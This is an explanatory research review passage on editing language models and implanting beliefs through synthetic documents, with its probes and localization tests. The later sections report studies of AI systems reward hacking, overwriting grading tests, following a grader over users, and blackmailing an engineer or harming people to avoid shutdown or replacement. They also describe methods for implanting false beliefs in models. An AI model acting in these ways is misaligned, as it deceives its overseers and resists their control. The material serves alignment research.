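The argument is right about the gap in the objective, but a shared objective does not prove a shared mechanism, and Liu and colleagues did not look inside the edited models to find the shortcut. There is better support for their more specific idea, that the edit links the subject to the object largely regardless of the words between them. This predicts that "Britain" will turn up in answers about Marco Reus's wife, and that mentioning the Louvre will make "Rome" more likely in almost any context. It also fits how these methods work, because the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so only later parts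 of the network can process the two prompts differently.

The true-or-false results, however, suggest that the edit does more than this. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model labelled true both before and after editing, so a high score mostly reflects verdicts that changed from false to true. MEMIT scored 64.6% in Llama on Multi-CounterFact, a substantial effect on a question whose answer does not contain the word "English". But the test includes no false statements, so it cannot detect a model that has simply become more likely to output "true". This is a real concern because a method called EMMET scored 74.1% in Qwen on MQuAKE, although the same model produced the new answer only 38.2% of the time.

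Negation is harder to interpret, because the failure might come from the model rather than the edit. Liu and colleagues report no score for the unedited models on the negated prompts. If unedited Llama often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then it handles its original facts just as badly as the edited one. It might also say "English" before any edit, which would be correct. A fair test would take facts the model knows, measure how often the unedited model repeats the original object after "is not", and compare this with how often an edited model repeats the new one.

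The closest available baseline comes from a much smaller model, an 83-million-parameter transformer that Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained for *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Its training data were artificial sentences, some of which contained "not", "true" or "false". The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The model's average error on this rule was already 0.22 before editing, so it had never learned what "not" meant, and the error was 0.23 afterwards. For sentences that called a statement true or false, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

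Llama and Qwen are about a hundred times larger than the small model and have had far more training, so they may handle "not" much better. Until someone tests this, the negation scores are weak evidence about what an edit leaves out. The true-or-false test is more informative because it compares the model's answers before and after the edit, and it is also the test on which editing harmed the small model. In both experiments, Liu and colleagues measured models after 2,000 edits, so some failures may come from accumulated damage that a single edit would not cause.

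### Measuring what stayed the same

A missing baseline also undermines many specificity scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, pointed out that these scores, which are meant to measure whether a model has changed, usually compare the edited model's answers with a dataset's answers instead of the original model's.

Researchers put 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE to an unedited Llama 3. Another model judged that only about 33% of Llama 3's answers agreed with the dataset. Even among those, Llama 3 produced the exact expected wording only 0.5% of the time, because a correct answer can take many forms. For example, "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Since the unedited model almost always fails this exact-match test, the test can hardly show what an edit has damaged.

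A common alternative, teacher forcing, scores each token of the expected answer separately, giving the model all the correct tokens before it. Once the model has received "Massachusetts", it can predict "Institute of Technology" even if it has stored no facts about the person in the question. Llama scored 40.6% on questions where its answer matched the dataset and 37.6% on those where it did not, so the score barely depends on whether the model can answer the question correctly. Comparing just two candidate answers misses any change that leaves their order the same.

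Teacher forcing can also inflate efficacy scores. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, had edited models generate their answers without teacher forcing and without cutting the output short. According to Liu and colleagues, some, but not all, methods then did far worse.

For specificity, Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model with its earlier self. For an unrelated question q, one such measure is

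D(P_before(· | q), P_after(· | q))

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the model's predictions for the next token before and after the edit. It needs no answer key, and it can register small changes. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used this measure in 2023. It showed that MEMIT disturbed GPT-J's predictions about ten times as much on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, including for words such as "Vatican" that a contest between "Paris" and "Rome" would overlook.

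The comparison shows how much a model has changed, but someone still has to decide which questions should have been unaffected.

### Training on the consequences

Some newer methods address these failures by training the model on more than the bare fact. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a failure that a test of one-word answers would miss. An edited model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then correct itself to Paris later in the same text. When Llama 3.1 was asked direct questions, this happened in 4.1% to 29.3% of cases, depending on the editing method. It happened more often when the prompt mentioned both cities and asked for details about the tower.

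The researchers then forced unedited models to begin each reply with the false answer and let them continue. Qwen 2.5 contradicted the answer 95.6% of the time. They conclude that inserting isolated facts is flawed in principle, since the contradictions appeared even though the weights were undamaged. But an unedited model is still likely to say Paris, so the experiment is better read as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the edits had made the model much less likely to contradict the new fact.

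A more useful result is that the rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6% when the prompt also contained a short story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the tower and rebuild it in Rome. Their method, CODE, is meant to make this effect permanent. A frozen copy of the model is given the story and acts as a teacher for a second copy, which is not given it. The second copy is first trained on the teacher's best explanations. It then generates its own answers while training pushes its predictions towards the teacher's.

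On two-step MQuAKE questions, CODE reached 67.0% accuracy in Llama 3.1 and 75.3% in Qwen 2.5, while the best method that inserts only the fact reached 35.0% and 34.0%. CODE's self-contradiction rate ranged from 4.4% to 11.9% across all question lengths. When asked why the fact was true, Llama gave the intended explanation in 66–77% of successful edits and Qwen in 83–87%, although the story was not in either model's prompt.

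The story accounts for only part of the gain in Qwen. After the same training without the story, Qwen still answered 62.0% of the two-step questions correctly, but it contradicted itself 54.4% of the time. In Llama, accuracy without the story fell to 14.8%. With CaKE, a rival method that trains on multi-step examples, Qwen did even better on the questions, answering 80.5–87.8% correctly, but it contradicted itself in 28.6–45.1% of cases. Working out a fact's consequences and sticking to the fact therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

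These gains take time. A single CODE edit took 569 seconds on one graphics card, and edits in a batch of 90, the largest tested, took 55 seconds each. Those 90 edits preserved general ability, whereas CaKE cut Qwen's MMLU score from about 72% to 39%.

CODE also changes the task, because the story specifies why the edited statement is true. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could be true because workers moved the tower, because Gustave Eiffel originally built it there, or because every map has been wrong. The right answers to many further questions depend on which explanation the story gives.

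### What should a rational believer change?

Hase and colleagues centre their critique on that choice. Researchers say that an edited model should update its other beliefs consistently. Philosophers call this problem belief revision, and have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a solution. Under the classical theory from 1985, known as AGM after its three inventors, someone who learns something that contradicts their beliefs should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, but the theory does not determine which beliefs those are.

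Hase and colleagues give the example of a model learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Nobody knows what probability the model should now give to Obama being American, so no benchmark can score its answer. Many ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places.

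The larger the change, the harder it is to list everything that should follow from it, so the edits that would test a method hardest are also the hardest to score. A good stress test would overturn a central belief, for instance by editing a model to say that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether that model should also say that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

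An edit also comes without a source or evidence. A person who hears that the tower is in Rome can consider who said it and whether they were joking, and might sensibly refuse to believe it. Developers may want a model to resist false claims from untrustworthy users, but the same model is supposed to accept whatever its editor writes.

RippleEdits and MQuAKE avoid some of these problems by testing consequences that follow with certainty, given the other facts. Most real consequences are only probable. To study those, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. A person's school, for example, affects their likely occupation:

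P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

where the sum runs over all schools. As an invented example, suppose 70% of school A's graduates are film producers and 10% are politicians, while for school B the figures are 10% and 60%. If the evidence makes it 95% likely that Grace attended A and 5% likely that she attended B, she is probably a producer (67%). If an edit reverses those odds, she is probably a politician (57.5%). A rational believer would change both answers.

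Hase and colleagues edited the small transformer with a rank-one version of LoRA, a method that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The model learned the new school every time, but when the occupation or a similar dependent fact should have changed as a result, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Facts about other people barely changed, so the edit would have scored extremely well on the standard measures. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

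It is also unclear whether language models have a way of revising beliefs that an edit could use. Pretraining teaches them to predict a fixed body of text and does not require them to update what they have learned when the world changes. *AGM-Bench* tested seven frontier models on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. The models usually accepted new information and remained consistent, but they also dropped beliefs that the new information gave them no reason to drop. Over a series of revisions, they kept information that had been withdrawn.

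Hase and colleagues see several possible explanations when an edit fails to spread to related facts. The method may be poor, or the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent with any method. The model may also lack a single set of beliefs, because it learned to imitate many authors who believed different things. In that case, an edit that works in one context and fails in another may have changed only what the model says when it imitates one of those authors.

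## Believing a fact and acting on it

Most cake recipes call for an oven temperature of about 350°F. A baker who believed the right temperature was 450°F would set her oven to it, expect the oven to wear out sooner, and argue with a colleague who said 350°F. Someone who had only memorised the sentence "cakes bake at 450°F" would do none of this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues implanted this claim and others in language models to measure belief depth, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining.

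A model's belief in a claim can be judged by three criteria. The claim has generality if the model uses it in tasks and reasoning that don't mention it. It has robustness if the model keeps to it after examining its own answer or being given an argument against it. The third criterion is internal representation, meaning that the claim should produce activations like those produced by statements the model learned as true.

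### Writing a world in which the claim is true

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many documents that take a claim for granted, does not begin with a layer or a causal trace. Slocum and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

1. They wrote a "universe context" for each claim, a description several paragraphs long of a world where it is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
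2. A language model listed types of document that might exist in such a world, such as textbooks and news articles, then thought of specific documents of each type and wrote them.
3. The language model criticised and revised each document once.
4. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They finetuned a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, training it to predict each next token as in pretraining.

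The main experiments used 40,000 documents per claim, about 20 million tokens in all, at a cost of roughly $80. For one document, training reduces

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's tokens. The model sees the tag but never has to predict it. It therefore learns to write about the subject after the tag, and has less reason to do so elsewhere. Without the tag and the web pages, SDF models tend to raise the implanted claim unprompted. A model with false beliefs about the drug Relyvrio, for example, might bring it up when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy.

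The universe context also eases a problem that Hase and colleagues raised, which is that editing a fact alone doesn't settle what follows from it. If a model is edited to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, someone still has to decide whether a year on Earth is the same length.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Paraphrases of the universe context were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model did much better on indirect questions as the documents became more varied. It made no difference whether the documents credited the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody.

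Implanting a belief deeply does not seem to require a complicated weight change either. Rank-one LoRA updates, which have the same rank as a ROME edit but usually change more matrices, implanted claims poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. This suggests that what the update is trained to fit matters more than its rank.

### Prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts by how plausible the model was likely to find them:

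| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
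| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to make the case for each claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the best. For AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method designed to protect existing facts, they broke each universe context into single-sentence edits, such as changing the best temperature for a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

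Three tests measured generality. In the first, the model had to complete a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it had to answer questions about consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. In the third, it had to make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. One estimate was of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

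Prompting and SDF passed these tests for most claims, though less often for egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It sometimes implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each edit did not reliably help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because its format suits triples. A sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify which amendment it means, and a longer subject phrase makes the key less distinct.

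When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while SDF models mostly kept it. The researchers told the models that someone had just finetuned them on something false, and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Some SDF models tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context.

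The models held egregiously false claims less firmly, and not always consistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a claim before training was a good predictor of how well the training worked, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

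Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues repeated SDF with six of the claims on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. One transcript about cakes mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still ended with 450°F. However, the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false. Longer reasoning may therefore not have involved much more scrutiny, which weakens this result as evidence of robustness.

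### Tendencies and pretence

A sceptic might say that language models have only a collection of belief-like tendencies, not definite beliefs that can be measured. The model that gave two views about gravity fits that description. The concept of belief depth allows for this, because depth comes in degrees and can differ between tests. But if "belief" means only a pattern of behaviour, it becomes more important to rule out that a model is producing the pattern by pretending.

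The evidence conflicts on whether instructions can expose a model that is only pretending to believe a fact. The model that passed four belief tests because its prompt told it to pretend also scored at or near 100% under two instructions meant to expose pretence. When Slocum and colleagues gave Llama a similar prompt to pretend, it did well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The two experiments used different facts and different wording, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

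One proposed remedy is to implant a claim that would hurt someone who acted on it, such as that bleach is a good sports drink. If a user then plans to drink undiluted bleach, a model that is only playing along should stop doing so. However, models do not reliably drop a role when staying in it could cause harm. DeepSeek's R1 went along with a harmful request in a scenario that the prompt labelled as fiction, and noted in its written reasoning that the scenario was fictional.

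### What truth probes detect

Truth probes look for belief in a model's activations, where acting should be harder. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector at the end of a statement, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones.

For the standard version, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted facts. An implant counted as successful if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false, for example 450°F true and 350°F false.

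SDF achieved this for most claims outside the egregious class, but so did prompting, even though prompted models often abandoned the same claims in debate. A standard probe therefore cannot distinguish a lasting belief from one a prompt induces for one conversation. It may be detecting what the model treats as true in the current context.

The adversarial version is stricter because the probe's training data include implanted claims. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probes identified most implanted falsehoods as false. They failed only on SDF claims about recent events, missing all of those set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it.

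An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a statement's activations consist of two numbers. Ordinary truths sit at (3, 1), ordinary falsehoods at (−3, −1), and implanted falsehoods at (3, −1). A standard probe, trained only on ordinary statements, might use the direction (3, 1). It gives truths a score of 10, ordinary falsehoods −10, and implanted falsehoods 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, so it labels the implanted ones true. An adversarial probe is trained on implanted falsehoods too and can use the direction (0, 1), which gives truths a score of 1 and both kinds of falsehood −1. In this example, SDF has moved the implanted falsehoods most of the way towards the truths, but their second number still matches that of ordinary falsehoods.

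That trace does not necessarily show disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. Signs of a hypothetical scenario counted against a statement, while signs of "normalness" counted in its favour. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which the probe may have detected. Including implanted true facts controls for training on synthetic text, but not for how surprising the text was.

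In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in Qwen3-8B's middle layers as it processed an answer. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt, these words surfaced well above the model's usual level. SDF models showed no such rise for the false fact they had learned, but they still showed it for other false facts. This supports the view that SDF does more than teach a model to suppress its doubts in the final answer.

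They also trained one model to treat whatever fact appears in a special part of the prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example gave a fact, followed by a document that assumed it was true, and the tests used facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt was 9% in the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, this model maintained its claims better than an ordinary prompted model but less well than one trained on the specific fact. Prompting is therefore weak partly because of how models have learned to treat their prompts.

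### How far an implanted claim spreads

A model that believes cake should be baked at 450°F should also change some related beliefs. To test for this, a researcher finetuned Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on documents supporting three egregious claims: the cake claim, that a dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Each claim had 20 related statements that it should make more likely. For instance, the dwarf planet's discovery should make it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The researcher used a truth probe to score the statements before and after training.

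In the smaller model, the probe's score for the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average for related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the score for the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for related statements fell from 0.47 to 0.45. Only the mathematical claim clearly affected related statements in the larger model. Its score rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and the average for related statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60. The smaller model also changed its scores for unrelated statements, so some of the change in related statements may have come from poor specificity rather than reasoning.

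These sets of statements are small, and the probe scores may be unreliable for the reasons above. Still, the results suggest that SDF's success on Fermi estimates does not prove that the model has fully revised its picture of the world. A model can use 450°F in a calculation that needs an oven temperature without having changed its general beliefs about bakeries.

Implanting falsehoods may also weaken a model's internal distinction between true and false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Two kinds of neutral conversation left the gap unchanged, but mathematical text reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material could account for part of the drop.

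Sutradhar and Roger found related damage with a different test. They measured how much more probability a model gave to "real" for 24 real things than for 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and an invented Ondari River. Training a model with SDF on a single fact removed much of this difference but hardly changed its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the problem.

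### From belief to conduct

A model that writes code to heat an oven to 450°F is already acting on a belief about the right temperature. But the task gives it the reason to act, since any model trying to write a correct recipe will use the temperature it believes is right. It is harder to say what a model should do differently after learning that factory farming is crueller than it had thought.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compares training on conversations with training on synthetic documents. Conversations expressing liberal or conservative views had less effect on models' answers as questions moved further from politics, but still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy or medical overdiagnosis changed their sentiment on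 direct questions about the subject, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of documents, because the subjects differed as well as the format. The conversations also trained the models to voice an attitude, which is closer to training the behaviour itself. A fact about factory farming is a reason for a model to suggest a different menu only if the model already gives some weight to animals, so the suggestion depends on values as well as beliefs.

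Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They used SDF to teach versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one training run, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A belief about the grader therefore affected behaviour, but how much depended on what training had already led the model to pursue.

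### Documents about the model itself

Documents about AI systems might affect conduct more directly, because a model that accepts a description of its behaviour can make that description true. In an early test at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). One set described Claude as often engaging in reward hacking, which means scoring well by violating the intent of a task, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour.

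Before this training, 4.1% of a Haiku model's responses to tasks that tempted it to cheat counted as reward hacking. The rate rose to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. These shifts are real but small, and realistic later training weakened them. It removed nearly all of the increase in deception and in attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program, but some smaller effects remained, such as telling users what fits their political views.

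A much larger effect appeared when the documents were part of the original training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In some runs they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well or badly. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes.

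The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and training on documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. On questions from a textbook not used to generate the documents, the good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples had no effect. After the usual later training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

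Choosing between two written options is close to answering a question about how AIs behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents in more realistic conditions. Researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of them, then gave it reasoning training without any safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the good and bad documents moved the model in the expected directions, though by less. In open-ended chat, the models trained on each set usually scored similarly, at or above the level of a model trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks with tools as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

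If the models had learned a belief about how AIs act and then acted on it, the bad documents should have made them worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent, and so helped the model learn good behaviour in later training.

Anthropic had more success with a different kind of document. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on documents that explain Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The researchers tested the model as an agent in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement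 learning.

This result conflicts with OpenAI's less than it seems to, because blackmail was also the one chat test where OpenAI's model did better with good documents than with bad ones. The designs also differ in that OpenAI used scenarios in which an AI makes a choice, whereas Kutasov and colleagues described a particular character at length and gave reasons for its conduct. OpenAI also used no safety training, so its experiment shows what the documents do without it.

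Reasons seem to help in conversations as well. Training on some 10,000 transcripts in which the model avoided such temptations reduced misconduct across three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues reduced it further, to about 1%, with a small set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This agrees with the ICML finding that views expressed in conversation carry over to other tasks. However, models recalled the constitution's content more accurately from documents than from the same material converted into questions and answers.

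### Documents that change later learning

Training on both documents and demonstrations can also work better than training on either alone. In model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues first trained models on documents explaining a set of principles about self-preservation, then on short conversations that followed those principles. They tested the models as email agents that learn they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. However, with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did nearly as well without the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

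A simpler experiment shows that the documents can change how a model generalises from later training. Li and colleagues gave two models identical training to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the cheese training, the first model favoured affordable options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

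In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents can have an effect that appears only after further training. They trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping their friends. For every character, the second habit appeared in 0% of responses after training on either the documents or the first habit alone. After training on both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model.

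Training on a similar but different habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, brought out the second habit at most 10% of the time. But when Hahm and colleagues prompted the document-trained models to show the first habit, without further training, the second appeared in about half of responses. A test of behaviour immediately after SDF can therefore miss what the models learned from the documents.

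Conversely, a model can pass tests of belief without the belief affecting its later learning. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated ways, but a prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable prevents this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether SDF could implant the same idea beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

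The model appeared to accept the idea. It approved of reward hacking in direct questions and related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its overall misalignment score ended between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before this training, but the pattern held without that test. When the researchers used the prompt instead of the documents, misalignment stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

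Jose and Stastny suspected that the documents had failed to break an association, learned in pretraining, between cheating and being a bad agent generally. To check that SDF could influence later learning at all, they wrote documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. The original model did not strongly associate the two. After training on these documents and then the same training in cheating, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often, though neither stage had that effect by itself.

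The cheese preferences and Ducky's habits were also new associations, so in all three experiments SDF worked when the association was new. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and their 200 million tokens of documents were few compared with the amount of text behind the association they were trying to break. More documents might break it. But their model had already passed behavioural tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, and those tests did not predict how it would respond to further training.

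## What control over a behaviour shows about its cause

Researchers often infer that if editing site L changes a model's behaviour B as intended, then L stores B. Meng and colleagues used ROME partly in this way. They changed a fact by editing a middle MLP layer, and took this as support for their theory that such layers store facts.

Even if changing one part of a system gives complete control over a behaviour, the behaviour may not originate in that part. For example, a technician can silence a radio by unplugging it, turning down the volume or cutting the wire to the speaker, but the music doesn't come from the plug, the knob or the wire.

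### Six claims in one

"L stores B" can stand for at least six claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Some change at L changes B as intended | Edit L and observe B |
| Sufficiency | A change at L alone achieves as much as a change to the whole model | Compare the edit with unrestricted training |
| Necessity | The model cannot produce B without L | Remove L |
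| Specificity | Changes at L affect B and nothing else | Edit L and observe other behaviours |
| Uniqueness | No other site would have served as well | Make equally good edits elsewhere |
| Understanding | Researchers know how L produces B | Predict the result of an intervention nobody has tried |

The claims get harder to establish further down the table, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. If a network computes an answer in a chain of steps, every step is necessary, but an engineer may be able to change the answer at any of them, so no step is the only place to intervene. If a network has two parallel routes to the same answer, either route may be sufficient, and neither is necessary.

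A successful edit shows only that the edit can control the behaviour. It doesn't show specificity, which would mean that the edit changes nothing else, or uniqueness, which would mean that edits elsewhere can't produce the same change. The earlier results on facts already count against specificity, since ROME's edit to Marco Reus's citizenship also changed answers about his wife. Uniqueness is the claim people most often assume without testing, perhaps because testing it means making edits in places where nobody expects them to work.

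### Where tracing points and where edits work

Causal tracing gives every layer a score for every fact, and ROME can edit any layer, so it is possible to check fact by fact whether edits work best where tracing points. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, did this for 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. They applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

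rewrite score = [P_after(false) − P_before(false)] / [1 − P_before(false)]

A score of 1 means the edited model is certain of the new answer. If edits work best where the fact is stored, this score should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, and close to zero in most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still worked.

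Hase and colleagues then used regression to see what predicted the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so once the layer was known, the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points.

Part of that contrast is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation among most layers for tracing to explain, and the main difference was between the last layer and the rest.

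Their further experiments are less open to this objection. They changed the editing task step by step to make it more like causal tracing:

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Normal | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely |
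| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make the true answer more likely |

The four new tasks were carried out with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of finetuning, one limited to a single layer and one to five neighbouring layers. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving far more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest for fact forcing with finetuning, the task closest to causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose one.

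The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for a tracing method that sets activations to zero, and for measures of generalisation and specificity. But both models are small and old, and all the facts were short English statements.

Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. But while a trace can correctly show that information about a fact passes through layer 17, it doesn't follow that layer 17 is the place to change it. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

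A little algebra shows why the two can come apart. Let u be the direction in the model's final vector that favours "Rome" over "Paris", and let J be the table of derivatives that describes how a small change at one layer affects that final vector. If the layer's MLP writes the vector m, its contribution to the contest between the two cities is roughly

uᵀJm

If an editor makes the layer write an additional vector d, the contest shifts by roughly

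uᵀJd

Causal tracing measures something like the first quantity, which depends on what the layer already writes. The editor chooses d, so the second quantity depends only on whether the later layers would respond. Suppose that J leaves vectors unchanged, u is (1, 0) and the layer writes (0, 3). The layer then contributes nothing to the choice of city, but an editor who adds (5, 0) still shifts that choice by 5 points towards Rome.

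Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute without changing any of them.

### Truthfulness at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with a broader behaviour than recalling facts, which was answering truthfully when a question invites a common misconception. The problem therefore may not be specific to facts, even though a model could have many places where it can look up a city.

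One study started from an existing method called inference-time intervention and applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in all. A researcher trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector to the output of each selected head. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers towards its average on true ones. The model then gives more truthful answers.

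Wang and Veitch first compared editing the selected heads with editing 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked significantly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most readers would take this as good evidence that those 16 heads control truthfulness.

The comparison was unfair, though, because the same activations were used both to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector, so its edit may fail because the vector is bad, even though a better one might have worked at that head.

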